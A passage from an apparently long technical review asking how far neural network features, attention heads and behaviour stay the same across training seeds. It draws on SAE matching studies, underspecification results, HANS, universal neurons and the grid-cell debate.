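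One of those conditions is that no small group of feature directions is linearly dependent. Twenty features in a plane violate it, because any third direction in a plane is a combination of two others. The two papers are therefore compatible. Most of a model's features may be identifiable, while some lie in crowded subspaces where no single set of directions is favoured.

Some of the unmatched features may be rare but real features that each SAE finds or misses by luck. Others may be mixtures. For example, one feature in the SAE with 4,096 entries responded to the word "transform", electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, which the largest SAE represented separately. Others may be arbitrary axes in a shared subspace. Training more SAEs would eventually find the rare features, and larger dictionaries should separate the mixtures, but neither would help with arbitrary axes. Luck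 alone is unlikely to explain the 35% of features that remained unmatched after nine SAEs, unless there are very many rare features.

### Retraining the model

Training the model itself with a new seed can also change its coordinates. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) claims that this change accounts for most of the difference between runs. McCann uses "polymorphism" only for networks that compute the same function in different internal coordinates, while here it covers all variation between seeds.

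The experiments use two kinds of transformer, a 104,448-parameter model that tracks nested brackets and Pythia-70M. For Pythia-70M, McCann compared nine models with different seeds. The comparisons use activations from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. McCann trained an SAE on one model and applied it, unchanged, to the activations of another. Negative explained variance means that the SAE did worse than guessing the average.

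| Measurement | Bracket model | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Features whose decoder direction has a match (cosine above 0.5) | At least 98% in later layers | At least 99% in middle layers, 62% in the last |
| Explained variance on another model's activations | Below 0 at every internal point | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| The same after one rotation | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of feature activity between models | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
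| The same after one rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

To find the rotation, McCann ran both models on the same inputs. Let X hold the activations of the first model and Y those of the second, with one row per token. The rotation R is the one that makes

‖YR − X‖

as small as possible, where ‖ ‖ has the same meaning as in the formula for CKA. The SAE then reads YR instead of Y. Sharing the input and output weights between models isn't necessary for this to work. Five bracket models with nothing in common except their training set-up gave explained variances between −1.53 and −0.58 before rotation and about 0.97 to 0.99 after it.

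### Problems with the rotation result

The first row of the table is hard to reconcile with the rest. McCann reports that the rotations between Pythia models look completely random. A random rotation in 512 dimensions would leave one model's features almost at right angles to the other's. With about 4,096 features per SAE, the best match for a typical feature should have a cosine of about 0.16, but McCann reports averages of 0.91 to 0.93.

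One possible explanation is that the SAEs all started from the same random weights and changed little in training. Their directions would then match regardless of what the models had learned. McCann doesn't say which seeds the SAEs used, but trained and evaluated the Pythia ones on only 65,536 tokens, compared with 8 billion in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. Paulo and Belrose raised a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs. They learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all of its SAEs had started from the same seed, and they suspect that this explains another group's success in matching features between layers. Repeating McCann's comparison with a different seed for each SAE would show whether shared starting weights explain the matches. Until then, the high match rates are poor evidence that the models share features.

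The recovered reconstruction is better evidence, but it doesn't show that individual features match. McCann also gave the bracket model's SAE random noise with the same mean and covariances as the real activations. The SAE reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, nearly as well as the rotated activations. Evidently, an SAE can reconstruct almost any data that has the same mean and covariances as real activations. The rotation's success still suggests that the directions with the most variance correspond between the two models, because fitting a rotation would not have aligned their activations if they responded to the inputs in unrelated ways.

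The correlations of feature activity test the features more directly, and they are much lower. For Pythia-70M, only 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5 after rotation, depending on the layer. McCann accepts that rotation doesn't explain all of the difference, but still describes SAE features as universal up to rotation. A more cautious reading is that rotation explains most of the difference in overall shape and part of the difference in features.

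*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* also compares features by their activity, using two embedding models from different developers. Of 131,072 features, about 11,000 (8%) had a match with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. The models also differ in architecture and training, so this isn't a comparison of seeds alone. But correlating activity requires no rotation, which leaves less room to improve the agreement by adjusting the comparison.

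The bracket models also seem to compute differently. McCann replaced ten components of each model, one at a time, with the component's average output and measured how much worse the model became. After aligning the weights of each pair of models as closely as possible, McCann used the effects in one model to predict those in the other, with correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69.

McCann's evidence that the rotations are random is weaker than it looks, because an orderly rotation could pass both tests. One test measures how far a rotation is from no rotation at all. The average distance was 31.99, and the expected distance for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is about 32. The other test found that the rotation angles were spread as evenly as those of random rotations. Suppose the second model were a copy of the first with every activation moved one unit along and the last moved to the first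 place. That shift has a distance of exactly 32 and perfectly even angles. McCann rules out a simple reordering of units, but the same shift along a different set of axes would have the same distance and angles.

If the models differ by a rotation that the weights can absorb, that rotation is only a change of coordinates, whether or not it is random.

These results come from one independent researcher working with small models. In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), McCann invites scrutiny of the randomness claim in particular. McCann also writes that the account would be refuted by a pair of models with at least 10 billion parameters for which rotation fails to improve the reconstruction.

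### When a looser rule is justified

A looser rule for comparing features shows that they are the same if the differences it ignores don't affect the computation. Rotating the residual stream roughly meets this condition, because the weights that read from it and write to it can be rotated to compensate. McCann counts this as a symmetry of the bracket model once a step that rescales the activations is merged into the neighbouring weights.

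Whether the directions within a shared plane matter depends on how the rest of the network uses the plane. In modular addition, neurons read the circle for each frequency at many different phases. No direction in the circle's plane is special, so if two SAEs learn different axes there, neither set of axes reveals anything about the network. But if a later layer of network A reads only the direction for red, a rule that matches only the plane of red and round discards the information that layer uses.

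Some real differences remain under the rotation rule, because a rotation can't change the angle between the activations for two inputs. For addition modulo 7, the numbers 0 and 1 are 51° apart on the circle with frequency 1 and 103° apart on the circle with frequency 2, so no rotation turns one circle into the other. Matching them also requires renaming the numbers. People who think that one abstract algorithm underlies the solutions allow this renaming too, and for a prime modulus it is justified because it is a symmetry of the task.

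Without such a symmetry, a looser matching rule may just make a match easier to find. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters. With only 100 inputs, if the activation vectors in each network have similar lengths and are nearly orthogonal, some rotation will align even two unrelated networks almost perfectly. McCann's batches are probably large enough to avoid this, but fitting the rotation on one set of inputs and testing it on another would remove the doubt.

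A matching rule should also find few matches when the model has no learned features. Matching directions between SAE seeds meets this requirement, since the share of stable features falls sharply when the SAEs are trained on a GPT-2 with random weights.

### Transfer of an intervention

If two models share a feature, changing it should have the same effect in both. Researchers can change a feature by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. They often find the direction by subtracting the average activations on one kind of text from those on another, such as negative sentences from positive ones.

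McCann found three such directions in one Pythia model, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them unchanged to the other models. The directions changed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but the effect was measured by KL divergence, which gives only the size of a change in the predictions and can't show that the effect was reversed. A direction with no meaning in another model might change its predictions just as much.

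The crucial experiment would be to rotate the directions before adding them. The abstract of *Polymorphism Is Rotation* says that a fitted rotation transfers steering directions between models, but the paper reports steering results only without rotation, and *Features of SAEs are universal* lists an improvement from rotation among its predictions. A convincing version would go as follows:

1. Find a direction with a specific effect in one model, such as making its text more positive.
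2. Fit a rotation between the two models on text that has nothing to do with sentiment.
3. Rotate the direction, add it to the second model, and measure whether its text becomes more positive, not just whether it changes.
4. Compare the result with the second model's own sentiment direction, the unrotated direction, random directions of the same length, and a direction turned by a rotation fitted to mismatched inputs.

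If the rotated direction works almost as well as the second model's own direction and the others don't, both models have the feature, but in different coordinates. If the rotation restores reconstruction but not steering, it has probably matched the overall shape of the activations but not that feature.

A similar experiment could test the shared subspaces in GPT-2. Researchers could remove the subspace spanned by one SAE's unstable features from the model's activations, then do the same for another SAE. If both removals damage the same predictions, while removing a random subspace of the same size does not, the model uses the shared subspace. Removing single directions within it would then show whether any of them has a special role in the model.

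## Whether what varies between seeds affects behaviour

Two networks can behave alike even when their features differ under every reasonable matching rule. Such variation is neutral with respect to behaviour. The usual evidence for neutrality is equal accuracy on a test set, but this is weak evidence because two networks with equal accuracy can get different examples right. Test examples also tend to come from the same source as the training data, so they include few of the unusual inputs on which the networks might behave differently.

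### Equal scores, different answers

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in seed. Their accuracy on ImageNet averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, but two of these networks typically gave different labels to 16% of the photographs. Two networks with that accuracy could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 48% of photographs. If their errors had been independent, only one of the two would have been right on about 37% of photographs, so the networks shared many of their mistakes but far from all.

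Van der Wal and colleagues also found disagreement between language models when they compared the multiple-choice answers of Pythia models with different seeds. They used a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Models of the same size usually had similar accuracy, but their agreement settled at about 0.5. If a question has four equally popular answers, a score of 0.5 means two models choose the same one 62.5% of the time. Agreement was higher early in training, at about 0.7, when the models were still bad at the questions. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect the models all began with the same wrong default answers.

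Some of this disagreement may be harmless. On a borderline input, a tiny difference between two networks can change the answer without making either network better. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates how much of the spread in accuracy would remain with unlimited test examples. It uses two sizes of BERT, a 2018 language model, each fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task) in 1,000 separate runs on MRPC, a test of recognizing paraphrases.

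| Model | Standard deviation of the error rate between runs | Estimate for unlimited test examples | Share of the variance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | 7% |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | 86% |

The differences between runs of the smaller BERT were mostly due to luck on the particular test items, while those between runs of the larger one were mostly real. The ResNets resemble the smaller BERT, since their ImageNet accuracies varied about as much as they would if errors were distributed among the networks at random (p = 0.20). It is therefore reasonable to think that no seed is much better than another on ordinary photographs, even though the networks disagree about particular pictures.

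### Inputs that the test set lacks

The seed's effect on behaviour changes when the inputs are unusual. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the data order and the starting weights of the final layer varied. On ordinary test examples, two runs agreed on 93.1% of labels on average. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

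McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. This fails for "The judge thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the judge".

| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Reused words, shortcut gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
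| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase added | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive sentence made active with the roles reversed | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Guessing would score 50% on the last three rows, so many runs must have been following the shortcut. Measurement error can't explain the spread, because the standard deviation for swapped sentences was 17 points and chance would produce only about 4 with 100 test sentences. But every run failed on passives, so someone who tested only those would have concluded that this architecture always learns the shortcut.

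There is some evidence of an internal difference behind this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that sorting the same 100 runs by their success on word-reuse sentences gives almost the same two groups as sorting them by loss basin. Two networks share a basin if there is a gradual path between their weights that avoids weights that do the training task badly. Equivalent networks can be in different basins if their units are ordered differently, but that is unlikely here because all the runs started from the same pretrained weights. A basin is a coarse property, though, and doesn't identify the feature or circuit responsible.

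D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They illustrate it with a simple model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D the number of days that the person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of

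β − 1/D

so early case counts determine only this difference. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, it is 0.2. With β = 0.45 and D = 4, it is also 0.2. But the model's equations give a peak at which about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and about 12% in the second. A fitting program that sees only the early data will return one pair or the other depending on where it starts.

The 50 ResNets showed the same pattern on altered photographs. On heavily pixelated ones, their accuracy averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times the spread on the originals. On brightened ones, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A network's accuracy on the originals only weakly predicted its accuracy on either kind. A stronger classifier, first trained on a much larger set of images, still varied by 1.9 points on low-contrast photographs, compared with 0.1 on the originals.

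D'Amour and colleagues also report that pairs of ResNets disagreed on 51% of the photographs in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar settings, and on 25% of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. This is weaker evidence than the spread in accuracy, because the networks were right on only 26% of ObjectNet, and networks that make more mistakes have more chances to make different ones.

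Their medical examples give mixed evidence. Ten eye-disease classifiers that differed only in their fine-tuning seed varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test (p = 0.007). For skin conditions, they tested whether accuracy varied unusually within each of four skin types. Only one of the four tests gave a low p-value (0.03), which could easily be luck with that many tests.

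Training never rewarded the networks for handling pixelated photographs, so I think the variation is neutral with respect to training, and it may drift from seed to seed as freely as a synonymous mutation does. But I don't think this helps anyone who wants to know what a network will do. A feature can be neutral for some inputs and not for others, so anyone who claims that a feature is neutral should specify which inputs the claim covers.

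### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

McCoy and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning, and guessed that redoing BERT's original training, or pretraining, would add more variation. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by pretraining BERT-large with five seeds and fine-tuning each result 20 times per task. The formula for dividing up variance applies here, with the pretraining seed in place of the task. Their published statistics give these approximate shares:

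| Measurement | Share of variance due to the pretraining seed |
|---|---|
| Sentence inference, ordinary test | 3% |
| Sentence inference, HANS | 16% |
| Sentence inference with spelling errors | 55% |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy | 71% |
| The same, reliance on gender stereotypes | 26% |

Both kinds of seed clearly matter, and their relative importance depends on the behaviour, though five pretraining seeds are too few for precise estimates. In the pronoun task, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. Reliance on stereotypes, measured as the correlation between a model's associations and the real share of women in each occupation, ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

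*The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports a similar result for BERT models with different pretraining seeds. A gender-bias score, averaged over five fine-tuning runs per model, was 0.45 ± 0.11 across models. If the pretraining seed made no difference, the spread would have been ±0.05.

Van der Wal and colleagues also found large differences in gender bias between seeds, but attribute these to unreliable benchmarks with few or poor questions. The repeated fine-tuning in *The MultiBERTs* only partly resolves this doubt. It shows that pretraining seeds differ consistently on one set of questions, but the seeds might rank differently on another.

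Training occasionally fails for a particular seed. Two of the ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in loss during training and finished with unusually low accuracy. A feature's absence from such a run is little evidence of whether a successful network needs it, so researchers who count features across seeds should report failed runs separately.

### Neurons shared between seeds

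These behavioural differences don't show which internal parts are responsible. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to count the parts that recur across language models. They ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models trained with different seeds and, for each neuron, found the most correlated neuron in each of the other models.

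For a baseline, they replaced the neurons in each layer of the other model with random mixtures of those neurons and searched for the best match again. A neuron's excess correlation is the average, over the other models, of

best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures

A neuron was classed as universal if its best match exceeded its baseline by more than 0.5. A neuron with a best match of 0.80 would therefore qualify if its baseline were 0.25, but not if it were 0.45.

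In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, and it was 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Many of these neurons responded to a clear feature of the text. One was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active in medical text.

The models may have more than 1% to 5% of their features in common. The baseline tests whether individual neurons are special compared with other directions in the same layer, so the count leaves out features spread over many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also say that no principled threshold exists.

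*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that removing universal neurons significantly raises the loss, and that removing those in the first layer has an especially large effect on predictions. This shows that the models use these neurons. Testing whether they matter more than other neurons requires removing an equal number of other neurons from the same layers for comparison. Some difference would be unsurprising, since Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights for their layer.

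### Attention heads across 50 seeds

Karan Bali and colleagues ran a larger comparison, this time of attention heads, in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained small transformers in 26 configurations, varying the number of layers (2, 4, 8 or 12), the number of heads per layer, the optimizer, and whether the layers contained anything besides attention. They trained each configuration with 50 different seeds, except for the two versions of the 12-layer model, GPT-2 small, which had five each.

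On a given prompt, a head's attention pattern is a table that shows how each token's attention is divided between itself and the tokens before it. Bali and colleagues measured a head's stability as follows:

1. Give the same 100 prompts to two runs, and compute the cosine similarity between the head's pattern and that of each head in the same layer of the other run.
2. Average each similarity over the prompts.
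3. Keep the highest average, which belongs to the head's best match.
4. Repeat this for all the other runs and average the results.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Other deep configurations were also least stable near the middle layers, and this dip was larger in deeper models. Allowing heads to match across layers raised the scores only slightly.

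Bali and colleagues also compared Adam, a common optimizer, with AdamW, a version that applies weight decay separately. AdamW made heads more stable in the 8-layer and 12-layer models and in all the attention-only models, and hardly changed the quality of the models' predictions. This fits their finding that layers with larger query weights (which help determine what a head attends to) tend to be less stable. The correlation was negative in 25 of the 26 configurations. Eight of the 26 have only two layers, where a correlation can only be 1 or −1, but it was also negative in all 18 of the others, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96.

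The residual stream was more stable across seeds than the heads were. Networks could therefore distribute computation differently among their heads and still produce similar summed outputs. But Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, which have different chance levels, so the size of the gap means little.

### What unrelated heads would score

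A stability of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated heads would score, which Bali and colleagues don't report. It must be above zero, because attention is never negative. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. On a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity is

√[(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / n]

| Tokens in the prompt | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
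|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two heads | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts lengthen from 5 to 50 tokens. The stability score also falls for two unrelated heads, so the drop may not support their interpretation that longer prompts bring out more differences between seeds.

Unrelated heads can also score highly on long prompts. If two heads each put 70% of their attention on the first token and the other 30% on different tokens, their similarity is about 0.84, well above the average in layer 5. Taking the best of eight candidates further raises the similarity expected by chance.

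The paper's nearest thing to a baseline compares each head with the others in its own layer. Heads resemble one another least in the middle layers and most in the early and late ones. In a layer where all the heads are alike, any head will have a good match in another run. The dip in match scores in the middle layers may therefore come partly from less chance similarity there. Query weights could have a similar effect, since larger ones generally concentrate a head's attention on fewer tokens, and concentrated patterns overlap less by chance. If weight decay makes attention more diffuse, it would raise the scores of related and unrelated heads alike.

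A simple control would be to find each head's best match among the other heads of its own layer in the same network. If its best match in another run is clearly better than that, the head probably recurs.

### Do the unstable parts matter?

Bali and colleagues also removed each head in one run of each configuration and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. They then correlated this damage with the heads' stability within each layer. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to become more negative with depth, which suggests that unstable heads matter relatively more in deeper layers. This result is tentative, because with eight heads in a layer, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 in magnitude to be statistically significant.

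Bali and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the finding in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that removing unstable SAE features does little harm. A difference in which seed was varied probably explains much of the conflict. Bali and colleagues retrained the model itself, whereas the other experiment retrained only the SAE, so GPT-2's behaviour couldn't differ between seeds.

The unit of analysis also matters, because an SAE has thousands of features but a layer has only eight to sixteen heads. If several heads do nearly the same job, the others can compensate when one is removed, and each is also easy to match in another run. A head with a unique job has no substitute and is less likely to be matched by accident. Redundancy could therefore make some heads look both stable and unimportant, even if the seed had no special effect on the important ones.

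One could separate these explanations by retraining the model while controlling for the SAE's seed, then checking whether features that fail to recur across models matter as little as those that fail to recur across SAEs. For heads, one would compare stability and damage only among heads with equally close substitutes in their own layer.

But even a clear answer about importance wouldn't settle whether the variation is neutral, because removing a part shows whether a network needs it, while neutrality depends on whether a different part would work as well. In modular addition, a network that has learned three frequencies may fail if it loses one, yet a network with three other frequencies can add just as accurately. Similarly, deleting a group of three DNA letters can ruin a protein, even though a synonymous change to the same letters would be neutral.

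A more direct test would measure whether runs with more similar parts also behave more similarly. Bali and colleagues' models would suit this test well because there are 50 runs per configuration. For each pair of runs, one could measure how closely the heads match and how often the models predict the same next token, on both ordinary and unusual text. If the heads' similarity predicted agreement on unusual text but not on ordinary text, the variation would be neutral only for ordinary text. As in other pairwise comparisons, the sample would be the 50 runs, not the 1,225 pairs.

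## What a new seed leaves unchanged

A feature may appear under every seed because of the task, but the runs also share an architecture, an optimizer, data and a required output format, and any of these could be responsible. The optimizer can matter, since changing weight decay made attention heads more stable across seeds.

Telling these explanations apart requires changing the shared choices and checking whether the feature still appears. Researchers did this at length in a dispute over whether networks that learn to navigate develop grid cells.

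### Grid cells in networks that navigate

A grid cell is a neuron that fires at many regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. On a map, these locations form a lattice of triangles, which researchers call hexagonal because each point has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells occur in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. The hippocampus contains place cells, which typically fire at only one or a few locations. Many neuroscientists think grid cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements, as a person might when crossing a dark room.

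If so, a network that learns path integration might develop grid cells too. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained recurrent networks to navigate using velocity signals. Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and keep an internal state between steps. The trained networks developed grid-like patterns, although the lattices were square. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) obtained hexagonal lattices and described them as "ubiquitous in path-integrator circuits".

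Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, 2022) trained more than 11,000 networks to see how general this was. They varied the architecture, the optimizer, the seed and many other settings, including the form in which a network had to report its position. Most of the networks learned path integration, with an error below 10 centimetres in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide. Fewer than 10% of these successful networks had anything resembling grid cells, even though a network needed only one unit with a high score for hexagonal symmetry to count.

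The exact percentage means little, because it depends on the mix of settings, and the researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before. The results for each output format are more informative:

| What the network must output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Its two coordinates, or its distance and angle | No |
| Its closeness to each of many fixed places, as a bell curve (Gaussian) | No |
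| The same, but with a ring of negative values around each place (difference of softmaxes) | Yes, with suitable settings |

All of these formats specify the network's position, and the third doesn't make path integration more accurate. The output units in the second and third are meant to resemble place cells, but the firing fields of real place cells vary in width, and many place cells fire at several locations. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the output units these properties, the networks navigated just as well but had no grid cells.

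### Why the output format matters

Sorscher and colleagues' theory explains much of this. Any pattern of activity across the arena is a sum of waves. According to the theory, the hidden units pick up whichever waves are strongest in the correlations between the target outputs at different places. Suppose each target is a narrow bell curve of width σ minus another that is twice as wide, and let A and B be the volumes under the two. If we ignore the arena's walls, the strength of a wave with frequency *k* is proportional to

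[A·exp(−σ²k²/2) − B·exp(−2σ²k²)]²

| Target | A | B | Strength at *k* = 0 | Highest peak at any other frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Difference of Gaussians with equal heights | 1 | 4 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Difference of softmaxes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |

A wave with *k* = 0 is the same everywhere, so it can't produce a lattice. The strongest wave varies across space only when softmaxes scale the two curves to equal volumes, and its wavelength is then about 6.5σ. The theory predicts that waves in three directions will combine into a hexagonal lattice if the hidden units can't have negative activations.

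The grid's spacing therefore depends on the width the experimenter chose, as Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed. In the brain, grid cells come in several groups, each with its own spacing, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one group to the next, but almost all the networks had just one spacing.

The last two targets in the table are easy to confuse. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) describes its targets as differences of Gaussians with equal heights, but the code used softmaxes. Networks trained on the targets the paper describes had no grid cells.

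Schaeffer and colleagues also tried 1,086 runs with other combinations of heights for which the theory allows a lattice. Only one run did better than the softmax networks. Two more runs with exactly the same settings but different seeds did poorly. Anyone who had trained only the successful seed would probably have concluded that those settings produce grid cells. (With over a thousand runs to choose from, one good score may just be luck.)

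### What the two sides still dispute

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that grid cells appear reliably when their theory predicts them and don't appear otherwise. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that this reply concedes their main point, because the theory is about the targets and not about path integration. They also disputed the theory's accuracy, because networks with targets in the predicted range often had no grid cells, and some networks with non-negative activations learned square lattices alongside the hexagonal ones.

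The disagreement is partly about how sensitive the result is to the width of the targets. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete found grid cells at a width of 12 centimetres but not at 11 or 13. The reply reported grid cells across that range in networks with 4,096 hidden units instead of 1,024. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their wider sweep with 4,096 units, the result was again highly sensitive to width.

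Gaussian targets are also in dispute. Sorscher and colleagues released code that produced square lattices using a more complicated architecture and 50% dropout, which switches off units at random during training. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the lattices disappeared if they reduced the dropout, lowered the learning rate or changed the optimizer, even though the network still did path integration well. Someone who changed only the seed in this code might have found lattices every time and attributed them to navigation.

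Sorscher and colleagues trained two recurrent networks and a simpler network that receives place-cell inputs and doesn't do path integration. All three learned square lattices from wide targets without a negative ring, and hexagonal lattices with the ring and a constraint against negative values. Grid cells can therefore appear without path integration, and most of Schaeffer and colleagues' networks learned path integration without grid cells. This is good evidence that path integration doesn't determine the grid cells in these networks. Sorscher and colleagues do call the negative ring essential in a summary on the first page of their 2023 paper.

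The output format is arguably part of the task. Simon and colleagues divide a deep learning system into architecture, data, task and learning rule, and define the task as the objective that training optimizes. The format affects both the data and the objective, so on this definition the task may well fix the grid cells. But that task is predicting a particular code for position, and the original claim was about navigation. The result then has the same weakness as finding a feature for redness in networks trained to count red pixels, because the objective already contains most of the structure the researchers hoped to explain.

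Navigation in the brain could still require grid cells, because the brain has other constraints. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete suggest several that might together be enough, including the need to represent a very large range of positions and to correct errors.

Their results also bear on comparisons between networks and brains. In one earlier study, networks trained with softmax targets predicted the activity of neurons in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did, despite the problems described above. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete suspect that networks whose activity varies in more dimensions simply give a regression more independent signals to combine. They found that such networks predicted the recordings better, but warn that this correlation isn't strong evidence. The concern about dimensionality applies less to Chen and Bonner's results, which compare single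 dimensions with brain activity.

### Features that recur but aren't required

Even if a feature appears in every ordinary run, the task may not need it. Image classifiers routinely develop class-selective neurons, which respond much more to one class of picture than to the others. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether classifiers need these neurons. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

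(highest class average − average for the other classes) / (highest class average + average for the other classes)

A neuron that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. One that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

Earlier studies had mostly removed selective neurons from trained networks, with conflicting results. Removing neurons after training can't show whether a network could have learned to do without them from the start. Leavitt and Morcos instead added the average selectivity to the loss, with an adjustable weight that could reward or penalize it. They trained 20 seeds at each setting.

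| Network and pictures | Change in selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet | Reduced | Rose by over 2% at the best setting |
| ResNet20 on CIFAR10 | Reduced by a factor of 2.5 | None |
| ResNet20 on CIFAR10 | Reduced by a factor of about 20, to nearly zero | Fell by about 2% |
| All the networks tested | Increased | Fell significantly |

The penalty might only have moved the selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons, where the measure would not detect it. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective combinations they could find, and these had become less selective too. Classifying these pictures evidently doesn't require nearly as much class selectivity as ordinary training produces. Comparing seeds could not have shown this, because ordinary training produces selective neurons whatever the seed.

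Biderman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ranadive and colleagues, which found that the selective neurons in finished networks are a remnant of early training. Biderman and colleagues also say that these neurons damage performance, which fits the results on Tiny ImageNet but not those on CIFAR10, where removing nearly all the selectivity made accuracy slightly worse. If every run goes through the same early stage, all of them could end up with the same remnant, even if it is of little use by the end.

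Other research suggests that runs do share early stages. According to the studies Biderman and colleagues review, image classifiers first learn how class averages differ, and only later learn more complicated statistics. The predictions of language models at first follow the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples.

### What a record of training adds

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should study how training produces a model's behaviour, not just the finished model. They point out that comparing models across seeds implicitly treats the details of each seed as noise. An account of the training process would also apply to every model it produces.

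Suppose a feature is present in four of ten finished networks. The other six may never have learned it, or they may have learned it and then lost it, as with the frequencies that die out in modular addition. These cases look the same at the end of training, but a record of training can distinguish them. We would then know whether to ask why the feature forms in only some runs or why it survives in only some.

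Features that recur across seeds can also change roles during training. Language models gain the ability to use earlier text as induction heads form. Later studies cited by Biderman and colleagues found that this ability can be limited to an early stage of training, and that models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorize it. Someone who found induction heads in ten finished models might therefore overestimate how much those models still use them.

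Timing alone doesn't establish a cause, since two things can appear together because both depend on a third. Researchers can test for a cause by changing when one of them appears. In one study that Biderman and colleagues describe, language models suddenly developed an internal representation of syntax shortly before their grammar improved. The researchers changed when this representation appeared and confirmed that it led to the improvement. This is stronger evidence of a cause than finding the same representation in many finished models. But the models in the study shared an architecture and an optimizer, so even a detailed record of their training can't show whether a model with a different architecture or optimizer would develop the same way.

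### Recurrent networks with different architectures

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained networks in 96 configurations, combining four recurrent architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty. They used 30 seeds per configuration, for a total of 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. For each configuration, they first searched for a good learning rate and other training settings, because otherwise a difference between architectures might only mean that the settings suited one better than another.

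In one task, the network receives three streams of input, each usually 0 but occasionally 1 or −1. For each stream, it has to output the last nonzero value, so it must remember that value until the next nonzero one arrives.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the networks in two ways. They first compared geometry, measuring how well a linear transformation could align two networks' activations. On this measure, the networks grouped by architecture and activation function. Some trained networks were more like untrained networks of the same type than like trained networks of another type, although only the trained ones could do the task.

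The second comparison used fixed points, which are internal states that the network's own update leaves unchanged, or nearly so. A fixed point is stable if the network returns to it after a small push. In the memory task, a typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered values. Between them were unstable ones, which directed the network to the right memory when an input arrived. To compare these arrangements, Maheswaranathan and colleagues:

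1. found each network's fixed points;
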